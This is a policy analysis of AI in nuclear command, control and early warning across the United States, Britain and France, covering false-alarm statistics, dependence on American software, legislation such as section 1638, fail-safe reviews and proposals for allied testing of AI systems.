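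Correll has gone further than Cotton in treating AI as part of the command's normal work. In March 2026, he called it "now integral" to the mission. At the command's annual symposium that August, he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks the Pentagon is carrying out while it replaces its bombers, submarines and missiles. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, quotes him as saying that decisions made now "will serve our nation for the next 50 to 70 years". Software is easier to replace than a submarine, but if that timescale also applies to command systems, a poor choice about AI could last for decades.

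None of these statements gives launch under attack as the reason for adopting AI. The connection comes from the timetable and the kind of equipment the Pentagon is buying. Cortino and Murphy quote the 2022 review, which lists better "tactical warning and attack assessment" and "advanced decision support technology" among possible improvements to NC3. The Space Force is also developing four new infrared satellites to replace the six that now watch for launches. Two more, for the polar region, are due to launch in 2028.

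### How far to believe an alarm

A faster warning is useful only if it is true. Cortino and Murphy describe the American standard as "always/never", meaning that the system must always carry out a President's order and must never allow a launch without one or by accident. A launch on a false alarm would arguably meet both requirements, because the President would have ordered it.

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change a leader's mind. The probability that an alarm is real equals the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

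P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001), or just under 1%. In a million days there would be about one real attack and a hundred false alarms, so a leader who believed every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time, even with an excellent sensor.

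| Situation | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor, quiet period | 1% |
| The same, but better software cuts false alarms to a tenth | 9% |
| The same, but extra time exposes nine in ten false alarms | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor of equal quality agrees | 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's errors | 50% |
| The same, with the extra time as well | 91% |
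| One sensor, in a crisis that makes attack 1,000 times as likely | 91% |

The figures for extra time assume that nobody dismisses a real attack while checking. Treating a day as a single trial is also crude, because two sensors would have to fail within the same few minutes to mislead anyone. But the comparisons between the rows do not depend much on the exact numbers.

The second sensor helps most, but only because it is independent of the first. If one AI model processes both feeds and repeats even one error in a hundred across them, confidence when the sensors agree falls from 99% to about 50%.

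In this example, better software and extra time can produce the same improvement. A President who wants to keep the option of launching under attack has very little time, so the improvement has to come from software. A Prime Minister with a submarine at sea can wait instead, eventually long enough to see whether anything explodes. Fast AI warning therefore adds little to the safety of a country's own decision if that country can wait.

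The last row of the table is the most worrying. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real in a quiet year has a 91% chance in a severe crisis, when about one such alarm in eleven would still be false. The difference comes entirely from the political situation, and a model trained on the heat and speed of missiles has no information about that. A person has to judge it, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he decided that a computer's report of an American launch was wrong and did not alert his superiors.

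Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the example of Petrov is too comforting. He cites a September 2026 CNN report about an incident in the war with Iran that involved AI and false intelligence about a Chinese ship. The incident was outside nuclear command and control, but in a crisis, similar false intelligence could raise a leader's estimate of the likelihood of an attack before any missile sensor raised an alarm.

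### American equipment and data in British forces

Britain needs fast warning less than the United States does, but it receives much of its warning from the American system. Fylingdales is part of a network of large American-designed radars, with other sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts and Greenland. These radars track missiles in mid-flight and confirm or correct the first report from the satellites. Cortino and Murphy note that American NC3 has to support allies as well as the President, so sharing warning is part of the design.

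Britain is also tied to the United States through its weapons. Its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and its fire-control systems are American. The US Navy is extending the missile's life to 2040, which will keep the two fleets on common hardware until at least then.

AI could reach British forces by at least four routes without a policy decision by the British government. All four are inferences from how the two countries share equipment, and no published source reports that AI has reached British forces by any of them.

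- *Warning data.* An American model could discard or rank tracks before the data reach British officers. The new satellites are an obvious occasion for such a change, because their ground software will have to change with them.
- *Missile maintenance.* If the US Navy used machine learning to judge which missiles in the pool were fit for service, British submarines would carry missiles that the software had approved.
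- *Fire control.* A software update offered under the 1963 Polaris sales agreement could include a machine-learning component that British crews would come to use as part of a routine refit.
- *Aircraft.* The F-35A will arrive with American mission software, which combines data from several sensors into one picture for the pilot.

Britain could refuse some of these changes. It could test a fire-control update and keep the old version, although maintaining a version that the US Navy had abandoned would cost money and might leave British crews without support. Warning data would be harder to refuse because Britain has no satellites that could replace the American ones. British engineers would need to be able to examine a supplied model to judge it. The European Leadership Network recommended in 2023 that Britain keep investing in research on how to interpret AI models, which would help engineers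 examine even American models.

London also has opportunities to ask. In his written answers to senators, Correll named the US–UK Staff Talks among the forums where his command engages allies on deterrence, along with NATO and separate talks with South Korea, Japan and Australia. He listed no equivalent talks with France. It is not publicly known whether the staff talks cover AI.

None of the four routes would break Britain's national promise of "human political control", but the joint commitment also covers how a decision is informed. To apply that commitment seriously, Britain needs to know which American software its warning has passed through. The ministry has never published a rule requiring anyone to find this out.

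A mistaken American warning would do limited harm in London as long as British practice is to wait. Officials might send another submarine to sea or move the Prime Minister to safety. Both steps are reversible, though Moscow might see them as preparations for war. Britain faces a much greater danger if the same false warning reaches an American President with ten minutes to decide whether to launch the missiles in silos. A British government worried about AI in nuclear warning should therefore care more about the quality of American software than about its own, which is another reason to use the staff talks.

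### National control and the French debate

France avoids most of these problems because it makes its own missiles, warheads and submarines and sends nuclear orders over its own networks. Fayet describes those networks as diversified, hardened and redundant, so that government orders get through in all circumstances. There is no obvious way for an American software update to reach these systems. If France adopts AI for nuclear command, the decision will very probably be its own.

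France's independence has never required every component to be French, as American help in the 1970s showed, and the same could be true of AI. French engineers could train a model on French data in a French laboratory and still run it on chips designed by an American company. France would control the model in most respects that matter in a crisis, but the United States could slow its development by restricting exports.

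A French military paper on AI, which Fayet summarises, focuses more on dependence on the technology itself. It warns that commanders could come to rely on AI without noticing, and it sets out a series of fallbacks. Systems should keep working when data links are slow, and then with no links and only partial local databases. The last fallback is for the armed forces to keep a minimum ability to operate without AI. The paper does not discuss nuclear weapons, but this last fallback would suit a force that has to work after an enemy's first strike.

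The same paper, however, predicts that command staffs will be fully interconnected with those of allies and partners by 2040, with some decision processes automated. French conventional forces, which support the nuclear mission, will therefore probably work with allied AI. A French bomber has to get past the same fighters and air-defence missiles on a nuclear strike as on any other. Fayet says that none of the military drones France was developing in 2023 would carry nuclear weapons, but some could escort the bombers or clear the waters off Brest that the missile submarines pass through. She also thinks that France probably uses AI-enabled tools in its Simulation programme, which certifies warheads by mathematical modelling because France no longer tests them.

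French experts disagree about whether AI should be used closer to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Réal wanted AI to help analyse an attack and present it to the authorities, because this could save time and even allow them to ask the other side for an explanation. Benjamin Hautecouverture, of the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, considers the effect on stability controversial and finds more risks than opportunities in the literature. He says some people who fear AI in nuclear systems now advocate a global no-first-use policy to reduce the risk. In 2018, disarmament campaigners objected that an Ifri report on military AI had left out nuclear deterrence. French researchers did not foresee a fully automatic system replacing human responsibility, but Fayet reports that they expected humans working with machines to make command systems safer.

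France's 2026 changes to its nuclear policy concerned the size of the arsenal, secrecy about its numbers and consultation with European allies. None of the published changes mentions AI.

The wider European role could still change what France needs. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026), Senator Jack Reed spoke of "growing discussions of alternate deterrence arrangements outside NATO" and asked Correll about the risk of overlapping or competing frameworks. Allies that depend on French protection would want to know what France sees in a crisis, and France would want warning of attacks on them as well as on itself. If France built or joined an early-warning system to provide this, then even though it has no silos to protect, it would also have to decide whether to use AI-assisted detection.

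### Whether automated threats work

Besides speed, accuracy and survival, a state might have a motive for removing the human from the launch decision altogether. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because a leader who carried it out would probably be committing suicide. Fear of death would not stop a machine. A leader who handed it the launch decision might therefore frighten an opponent into backing down, much as a driver in a game of chicken might by throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

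In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on the British public and Members of Parliament. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official credited with writing the American declaration of 2023. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

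In one version, Putin keeps control of the weapons. In the other, Russian AI will launch them automatically when early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
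|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Separate groups read each version | The same, with milder wording | Everyone read both versions, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
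| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The first survey told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second survey because a real system might include an override. With this milder wording, automating the threat no longer had a significant effect on support for defying it. Even in the first survey, between 42% and 47% of people supported defying Putin in each version, though the share strongly opposed to defying him rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated.

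The result for MPs is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to fight when the threat was automated, although they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about their estimate and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they expected an automated system to give them an easier excuse for backing down. The nine-point difference is a net change of about ten of the 117 MPs. MPs also saw the two versions one after the other, which may have led some to look for a difference, though the random order should have balanced out any effect of reading one first.

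Schwartz and Horowitz describe their findings as "somewhat inconsistent". Their later article for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), is less careful. It reports that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down", without distinguishing between the samples. The MPs did not find automated threats more credible, and greater willingness to back down was not established in the second public sample.

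The experiments also leave out the biggest practical difficulty, proving that the machine is on. Real intelligence agencies could seldom be sure that it was, and Putin might be bluffing or might have kept a secret override. Respondents also risked nothing by their answers. Few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons, and no Prime Minister or military adviser is known to have taken part.

The findings also give the three allies little reason to abandon their joint commitment. They concern a British reaction to a Russian threat made in support of an invasion. If the effect is real, it could give Russia a motive to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia, unlike the three allies and China, had made no pledge of human control, though Russia has since published its own statement on the subject.

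A stronger version of the argument would apply to the allies. Extended deterrence has always suffered from doubt that a President would risk American cities for Estonia, and an automatic response would remove the President's chance to hesitate. The experiments did not test whether an ally's automated guarantee would reassure anyone. Europeans might fear it more than they valued it, given how much automation raised the British public's fear of an accident. A government that relied on the guarantee would also lose its chance to be consulted, because the system would fire without waiting for consultation.

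Some American writers want automation for a different reason. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own version of Dead Hand, a semi-automatic Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. They worry that new weapons leave a President too little time to respond, which is also the problem behind launch under attack. Yet even Dead Hand left the launch to a human. When its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it found no link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. British letters of last resort serve the same purpose through sealed instructions to a submarine commander.

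## Who checks the use of AI in each country's nuclear forces

In December 2024 Congress wrote part of the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons into law, while Britain and France have kept theirs as government policy. The promise has spread among the three allies much more easily than any means of checking it, because checks depend on each country's constitution. Congress often rewrites a President's defence plans, but a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the French President decides nuclear policy.

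### What section 1638 binds

The American provision is section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy and spending limits. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces both parts of the section in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. One part is a "sense of Congress", or formal opinion, that AI offers opportunities in early-warning networks, secure communications, planning and warhead modelling, but that "particular care" is needed to ensure the software does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

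The other part is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three things that AI must leave intact: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a President's decision.

Section 1638 is a statement of policy. It sets out what Congress wants from the executive branch, and committees can cite it at hearings. It does not create an offence, give anyone a right to sue or cut off money. It also does not name an official to enforce it, set a test, require a report or define "positive human actions". If a command let software validate launch orders without a human check, it would violate declared policy, but Congress would still have to find out and then pass a stronger law or withhold funds.

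The rule on software that might help launch nuclear missiles uses the word "should", but Congress has made the minimum number of intercontinental missiles a binding requirement. Every year since fiscal year 2017, it has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 of them, according to *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 moved that minimum into the permanent code of federal law.

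Section 1638 leaves a bigger gap in early warning. It mentions early-warning networks only in its first part, as an opportunity for using AI. An AI model could report an attack that isn't happening without impairing any of the safeguards the section protects, which are the working of the weapons, the validation of orders and the requirement for human action.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* overstates the novelty and force of section 1638. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, called it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, but the Nuclear Posture Review had promised a human in the loop two years earlier. Encode also wrote that the provision "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making, but the clause uses "should," so it guarantees very little. Encode's account is better evidence of the provision's origins.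 The group worked with the offices of the Senate and House armed services committees, which suggests that the provision came from a domestic campaign rather than allied influence.

### Later bills and a Pentagon order

Congress has repeatedly legislated on military AI, partly because the defence bill is one of the few laws it reliably passes. According to Lawfare, most federal AI legislation passed since late 2022 has gone through that bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 created a steering committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. The legal research group LawAI also lists security requirements for buying AI and a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. All of these concern the Pentagon's AI in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows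 that AI has its own subtitle in the part of the act on cyberspace. The model framework might cover a nuclear system, but as far as the published summaries show, it was not drafted specifically for nuclear command.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026) traces the ban to a bipartisan 2023 proposal in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would be a true but narrow prohibition, close to what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026).

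The committee's general rules might help the informing stage more than its nuclear ban would. They would require covered systems to give operators adequate monitoring data, record how they selected targets, and let a person take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Allies can learn little from the absence of nuclear accidents, so the near-miss records would be the most useful information Washington could share with them. The Pentagon's operational test office would do the testing, but the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

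The House committee's text took a different approach, with a plan for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording comes closer to "informing" than anything in section 1638, although the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). On 23 July, the sponsors of a motion to take up the Senate's bill withdrew the motion, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Neither version had become law by early December.

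Meanwhile the Pentagon was removing another possible check, the companies that supply its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the department then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

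The dispute did not concern nuclear command. But if a supplier may not add its own limits, the only limits left are those in law and Pentagon policy, and the law so far prohibits almost no uses of AI in nuclear forces outright.

### The American fail-safe review

Congress had already ordered a fail-safe review, which is more demanding than section 1638. In such a review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The defence act for fiscal year 2022 required the Secretary of Defense to charter an independent advisory committee to carry one out, according to the *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation. NTI's leaders, the former senator Sam Nunn and the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, had campaigned for the review since 2020.

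The review covers nuclear weapons and NC3, as well as the systems that detect and assess an attack, which section 1638 leaves out. Its aims include preventing a launch on a false warning. It examines how the whole chain might fail rather than whether a person is present at the end. The committee can only advise, and most of what it learns has to stay secret.

Taking such advice seriously has a good precedent. In the early 1990s, a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, examined American nuclear safeguards at the Pentagon's request. It recommended coded controls for missile submarines, and the Navy later installed them. By contrast, none of the allied declarations on human control is known to have led to a change in equipment.

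But reviews thirty years apart cannot keep up with changes in software. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every country with nuclear weapons to hold periodic reviews that take account of AI. She argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

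Williams also points out that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A committee of retired commanders and weapons scientists might have been ideal in 1991, but it would miss much of what could go wrong now. The committee would also have to examine intelligence analysis and cyber operations, which are outside NC3.

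### Britain: a temporary committee and the ministry's own rules

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems conducted Britain's most prominent parliamentary examination of the subject. Its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, dealt mostly with conventional weapons but urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In its February 2024 reply, the government stood by its promise of human political control but did not adopt the ban.

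Ministers had a reasonable case for refusing a complete ban. It would exclude software that spots a broken sensor as well as software that recommends a strike, and Britain could hardly apply it to warning data from the United States. But they could have listed permitted and forbidden uses, which would have been more informative than their general promise. The Lords had set up the committee for a single inquiry, so it closed after reporting and could not press the government for a better answer.

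The Ministry of Defence's rules are more practical than the exchange with the Lords. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, was published in November 2024 and applies across defence. Teams must address safety, security, testing, legal and ethical risks, and human control throughout a system's life. The ministry's staff must follow the directive, but ministers can change it without Parliament's approval.

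The directive is broad enough to cover nuclear forces, but whether it is applied to them in practice is unknown because the ministry has published no assessment of a nuclear system under these rules. American equipment would also be difficult to check. To test a component of the Trident fire-control system, or a model that filtered warning data, a British team would need information that only the United States could provide. The rules require the team to seek evidence, but they cannot compel a foreign supplier to provide it.

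Britain also has an internal regulator for defence nuclear safety. It deals with hazards such as reactor accidents and the handling of warheads, not with whether a warning is true. The ministry's AI ethics panel can advise on principles but cannot stop a project. Members of Parliament can ask ministers about AI in nuclear operations. When one member asked, Luke Pollard replied with the 2022 formula.

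### France: control by and for the President

French nuclear forces have a formal system of checks, which exists to guarantee that the President can always commit the forces or stop them. The Defence Code provides for "government control" of nuclear deterrence, which covers the order to engage the forces, whether they act as ordered, and the integrity of the weapons and equipment. This control would presumably cover software that altered or delayed a presidential order. It might not cover software that gave the President a misleading picture of an attack, because the order would still be authentic and the forces would still obey it.

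The French parliament approves funding for nuclear weapons through multi-year programme laws and annual budgets. Its defence committees question officials about deterrence, often in closed session. A parliamentary inquiry can demand official documents, except secret ones on national defence, and the results of any useful test of nuclear command software would very probably be secret. Parliament could therefore refuse to fund a programme, but it would struggle to find out about any faults in the software.

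France's armed forces ministry has had an ethics committee since January 2020. In a 2021 opinion, the committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted systems with some autonomy under human command, which is also the ministry's position. But the committee advises the minister, who does not decide on nuclear use. Since 2024 the ministry has also had a defence AI agency, AMIAD. The agency has no published role in nuclear command, and it would be a poor independent check even if it had one, because it exists mainly to develop AI and spread it through the armed forces.

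| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the promise in law? | Partly, as a statement of policy on executing decisions | No; it is government policy | No published law on AI; decrees reserve the nuclear order to the President |
| Who tests the systems? | Pentagon offices and the commands that use them; Congress also required an outside fail-safe review | The ministry and its suppliers, under the ministry's rules | State bodies within the President's system of control |
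| What must the government publish about AI in NC3? | Nothing specific; Congress can require reports, which may be secret | Nothing specific; ministers answer parliamentary questions | Nothing specific |
| Who can demand a correction? | The President and the Defense Secretary; Congress, by law or through the budget | The Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary; Parliament mostly by questions and recommendations | The President; parliament mostly through the budget |

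Congress has by far the strongest powers of the three legislatures but has used them sparingly. No British or French law is modeled on section 1638, and neither government has announced an outside review like the one Congress ordered. One would expect this if the allies share a diplomatic position and little else. An American statute does not make the French President more willing to let outsiders inspect France's command system, and the British government has no domestic opponent with the power to insist on a review.

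### No published reviewer for the alliance

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group could examine AI without any change to its purpose, because NATO says the group's work includes the safety, security and survivability of nuclear weapons, as well as communications and information systems. But NATO has published nothing that assigns the group to review AI, and France would not take part in a review because it does not belong to the group. NATO's board for data and AI includes every member of the alliance but deals with military AI in general.

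The bilateral bodies have no published role in checking software either. The United States and Britain have a joint group on the missile programme and staff talks on deterrence, and Britain and France have the steering group they created at Northwood. Officials may well discuss software checks in any of these, but if they do so in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has the power to reject a bad system.

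Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has common technical standards for its machines but no common rules on the authority under which they act. One ally may require a person to authorise each attack, while another lets a weapon select targets within an approved area. If their systems work together at high speed, responsibility for an attack could lie with the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander who set up the network. NATO's principles require accountability but do not specify in advance which of the three is responsible.

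Oktenli writes about conventional weapons, and the nuclear case differs because each of the three leaders decides alone. But the same problem arises when allies share warning data. Suppose, with invented figures, that American software passes on every track it rates at least 20% likely to be a missile, while a British rule requires an officer to see anything above 5%. A track rated at 10% would never reach London. The American threshold therefore determines what the British officer sees, even if the two countries' computers exchange data perfectly and both governments follow their own rules.

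Conventional operations could also draw the allies into a nuclear crisis. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that AI-enabled conventional weapons could target an adversary's nuclear command infrastructure. If one member's permissive rule allowed an allied system to attack a Russian warning radar, Moscow would be unlikely to distinguish that member from the rest of the alliance.

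As a remedy, Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form, that a shared system apply the strictest threshold and record which one it used, and that allies rehearse disagreements in exercises. Applying the strictest threshold works for firing a weapon, where a human veto is plainly stricter than none, but it works badly for warning. Passing on more tracks reduces the risk of missing an attack but increases the number of false alarms, so neither passing on more nor passing on fewer is simply the cautious choice.

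The record would be more useful to nuclear allies. An American warning sent to London could include a label identifying the software, its threshold and the number of tracks it had rejected. British officers could then ask to see the rejected tracks. Shanahan wants American leaders to require such disclosure from their own analysts, and the label would extend it to allies.

### Definitions, parallel reviews and risk assessments

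Shared definitions would be the easiest of the proposed safeguards to adopt. Su and colleagues point out that even the meaning of "NC3" varies. The American definition covers a broad set of infrastructure, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. Two governments could therefore agree to keep AI out of NC3 but mean different systems.

The three allies have less left to agree on, since their policies already share a sentence. They would still have to agree what "critical" means in it, perhaps by listing the actions that no government may hand to a machine. France in particular might prefer to keep the word vague, but the list could bind all three governments even if they kept it secret among themselves.

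Parallel fail-safe reviews would require more of governments. Each state would examine its own systems with its own cleared experts, at about the same time and with some questions in common, so Britain and France would not have to let Americans inspect their command posts. Britain could also use its review to trace which parts of its warning and launch equipment depend on American models. Making the reviews independent would be harder, because a French reviewer would need access that only the President could grant, and the President could withhold the findings.

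FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* offers the most detailed plan for testing individual systems, though only for the United States. Five military and nuclear bodies, including Strategic Command and the research agency DARPA, would jointly write a standard assessment with three parts:

- how often a model produces confident falsehoods, on data that resembles its real use;
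- how far operators rely on it too much, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators together withstand simulated attacks, such as poisoned training data.

The assessment would be stricter for AI used in warning and advice than for AI used to model how warheads age, where a mistake is less urgent. The memo also proposes that DARPA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defence and energy departments coordinate work on the arsenal.

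Testing operators along with the software is the best part of the plan, because a promise of human control depends on whether the operators catch errors. The plan's weakness is that Strategic Command would help write and carry out the assessment, and then use the systems. The command knows the most about the work, but it also wants the speed that AI offers. An outside fail-safe committee could review the assessments, which is a good reason to pursue the two proposals together.

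### What allies can compare in secret

The usual objection to such checks is secrecy. If a government revealed which sensors its software trusts, or what makes it discard a track, an enemy could learn to fool it. Test results would show where the system is weakest. Even allies have reasons to withhold these details from each other, since a leak in one country could expose another's forces.

The objection is strong against publishing results but much weaker against comparing methods. Without describing any system, governments could agree on how to plant a false alarm in an exercise, how tired the operators should be and what counts as catching the error. The statistical methods are already public. If operators catch 299 planted false alarms in a row, testers can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 100 under those conditions. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 with the same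 confidence would take about 3,000 catches in a row. An ally told only that a system had "passed" after twenty exercises would therefore know that the test proved little.

States have discussed nuclear safety methods across much wider political divides. The United States reportedly offered the Soviet Union information on its coded locks in 1971, though it certainly would not have shared its war plans. Williams's proposal for reviews in all nuclear-armed countries depends on the same distinction between safety methods and war plans. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in *Arms Control Today* in November 2026, had a similar aim and called for cooperative agreements to turn human launch authority into "operational safeguards".

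Comparing methods cannot prove that a government uses them, because a state could describe a test and never run it. Some methods, such as a test built around a particular satellite's blind spot, would also reveal secrets. France could accept these limits fairly easily. Britain, which relies on American warning data, has a stronger claim to see American results as well as American methods.
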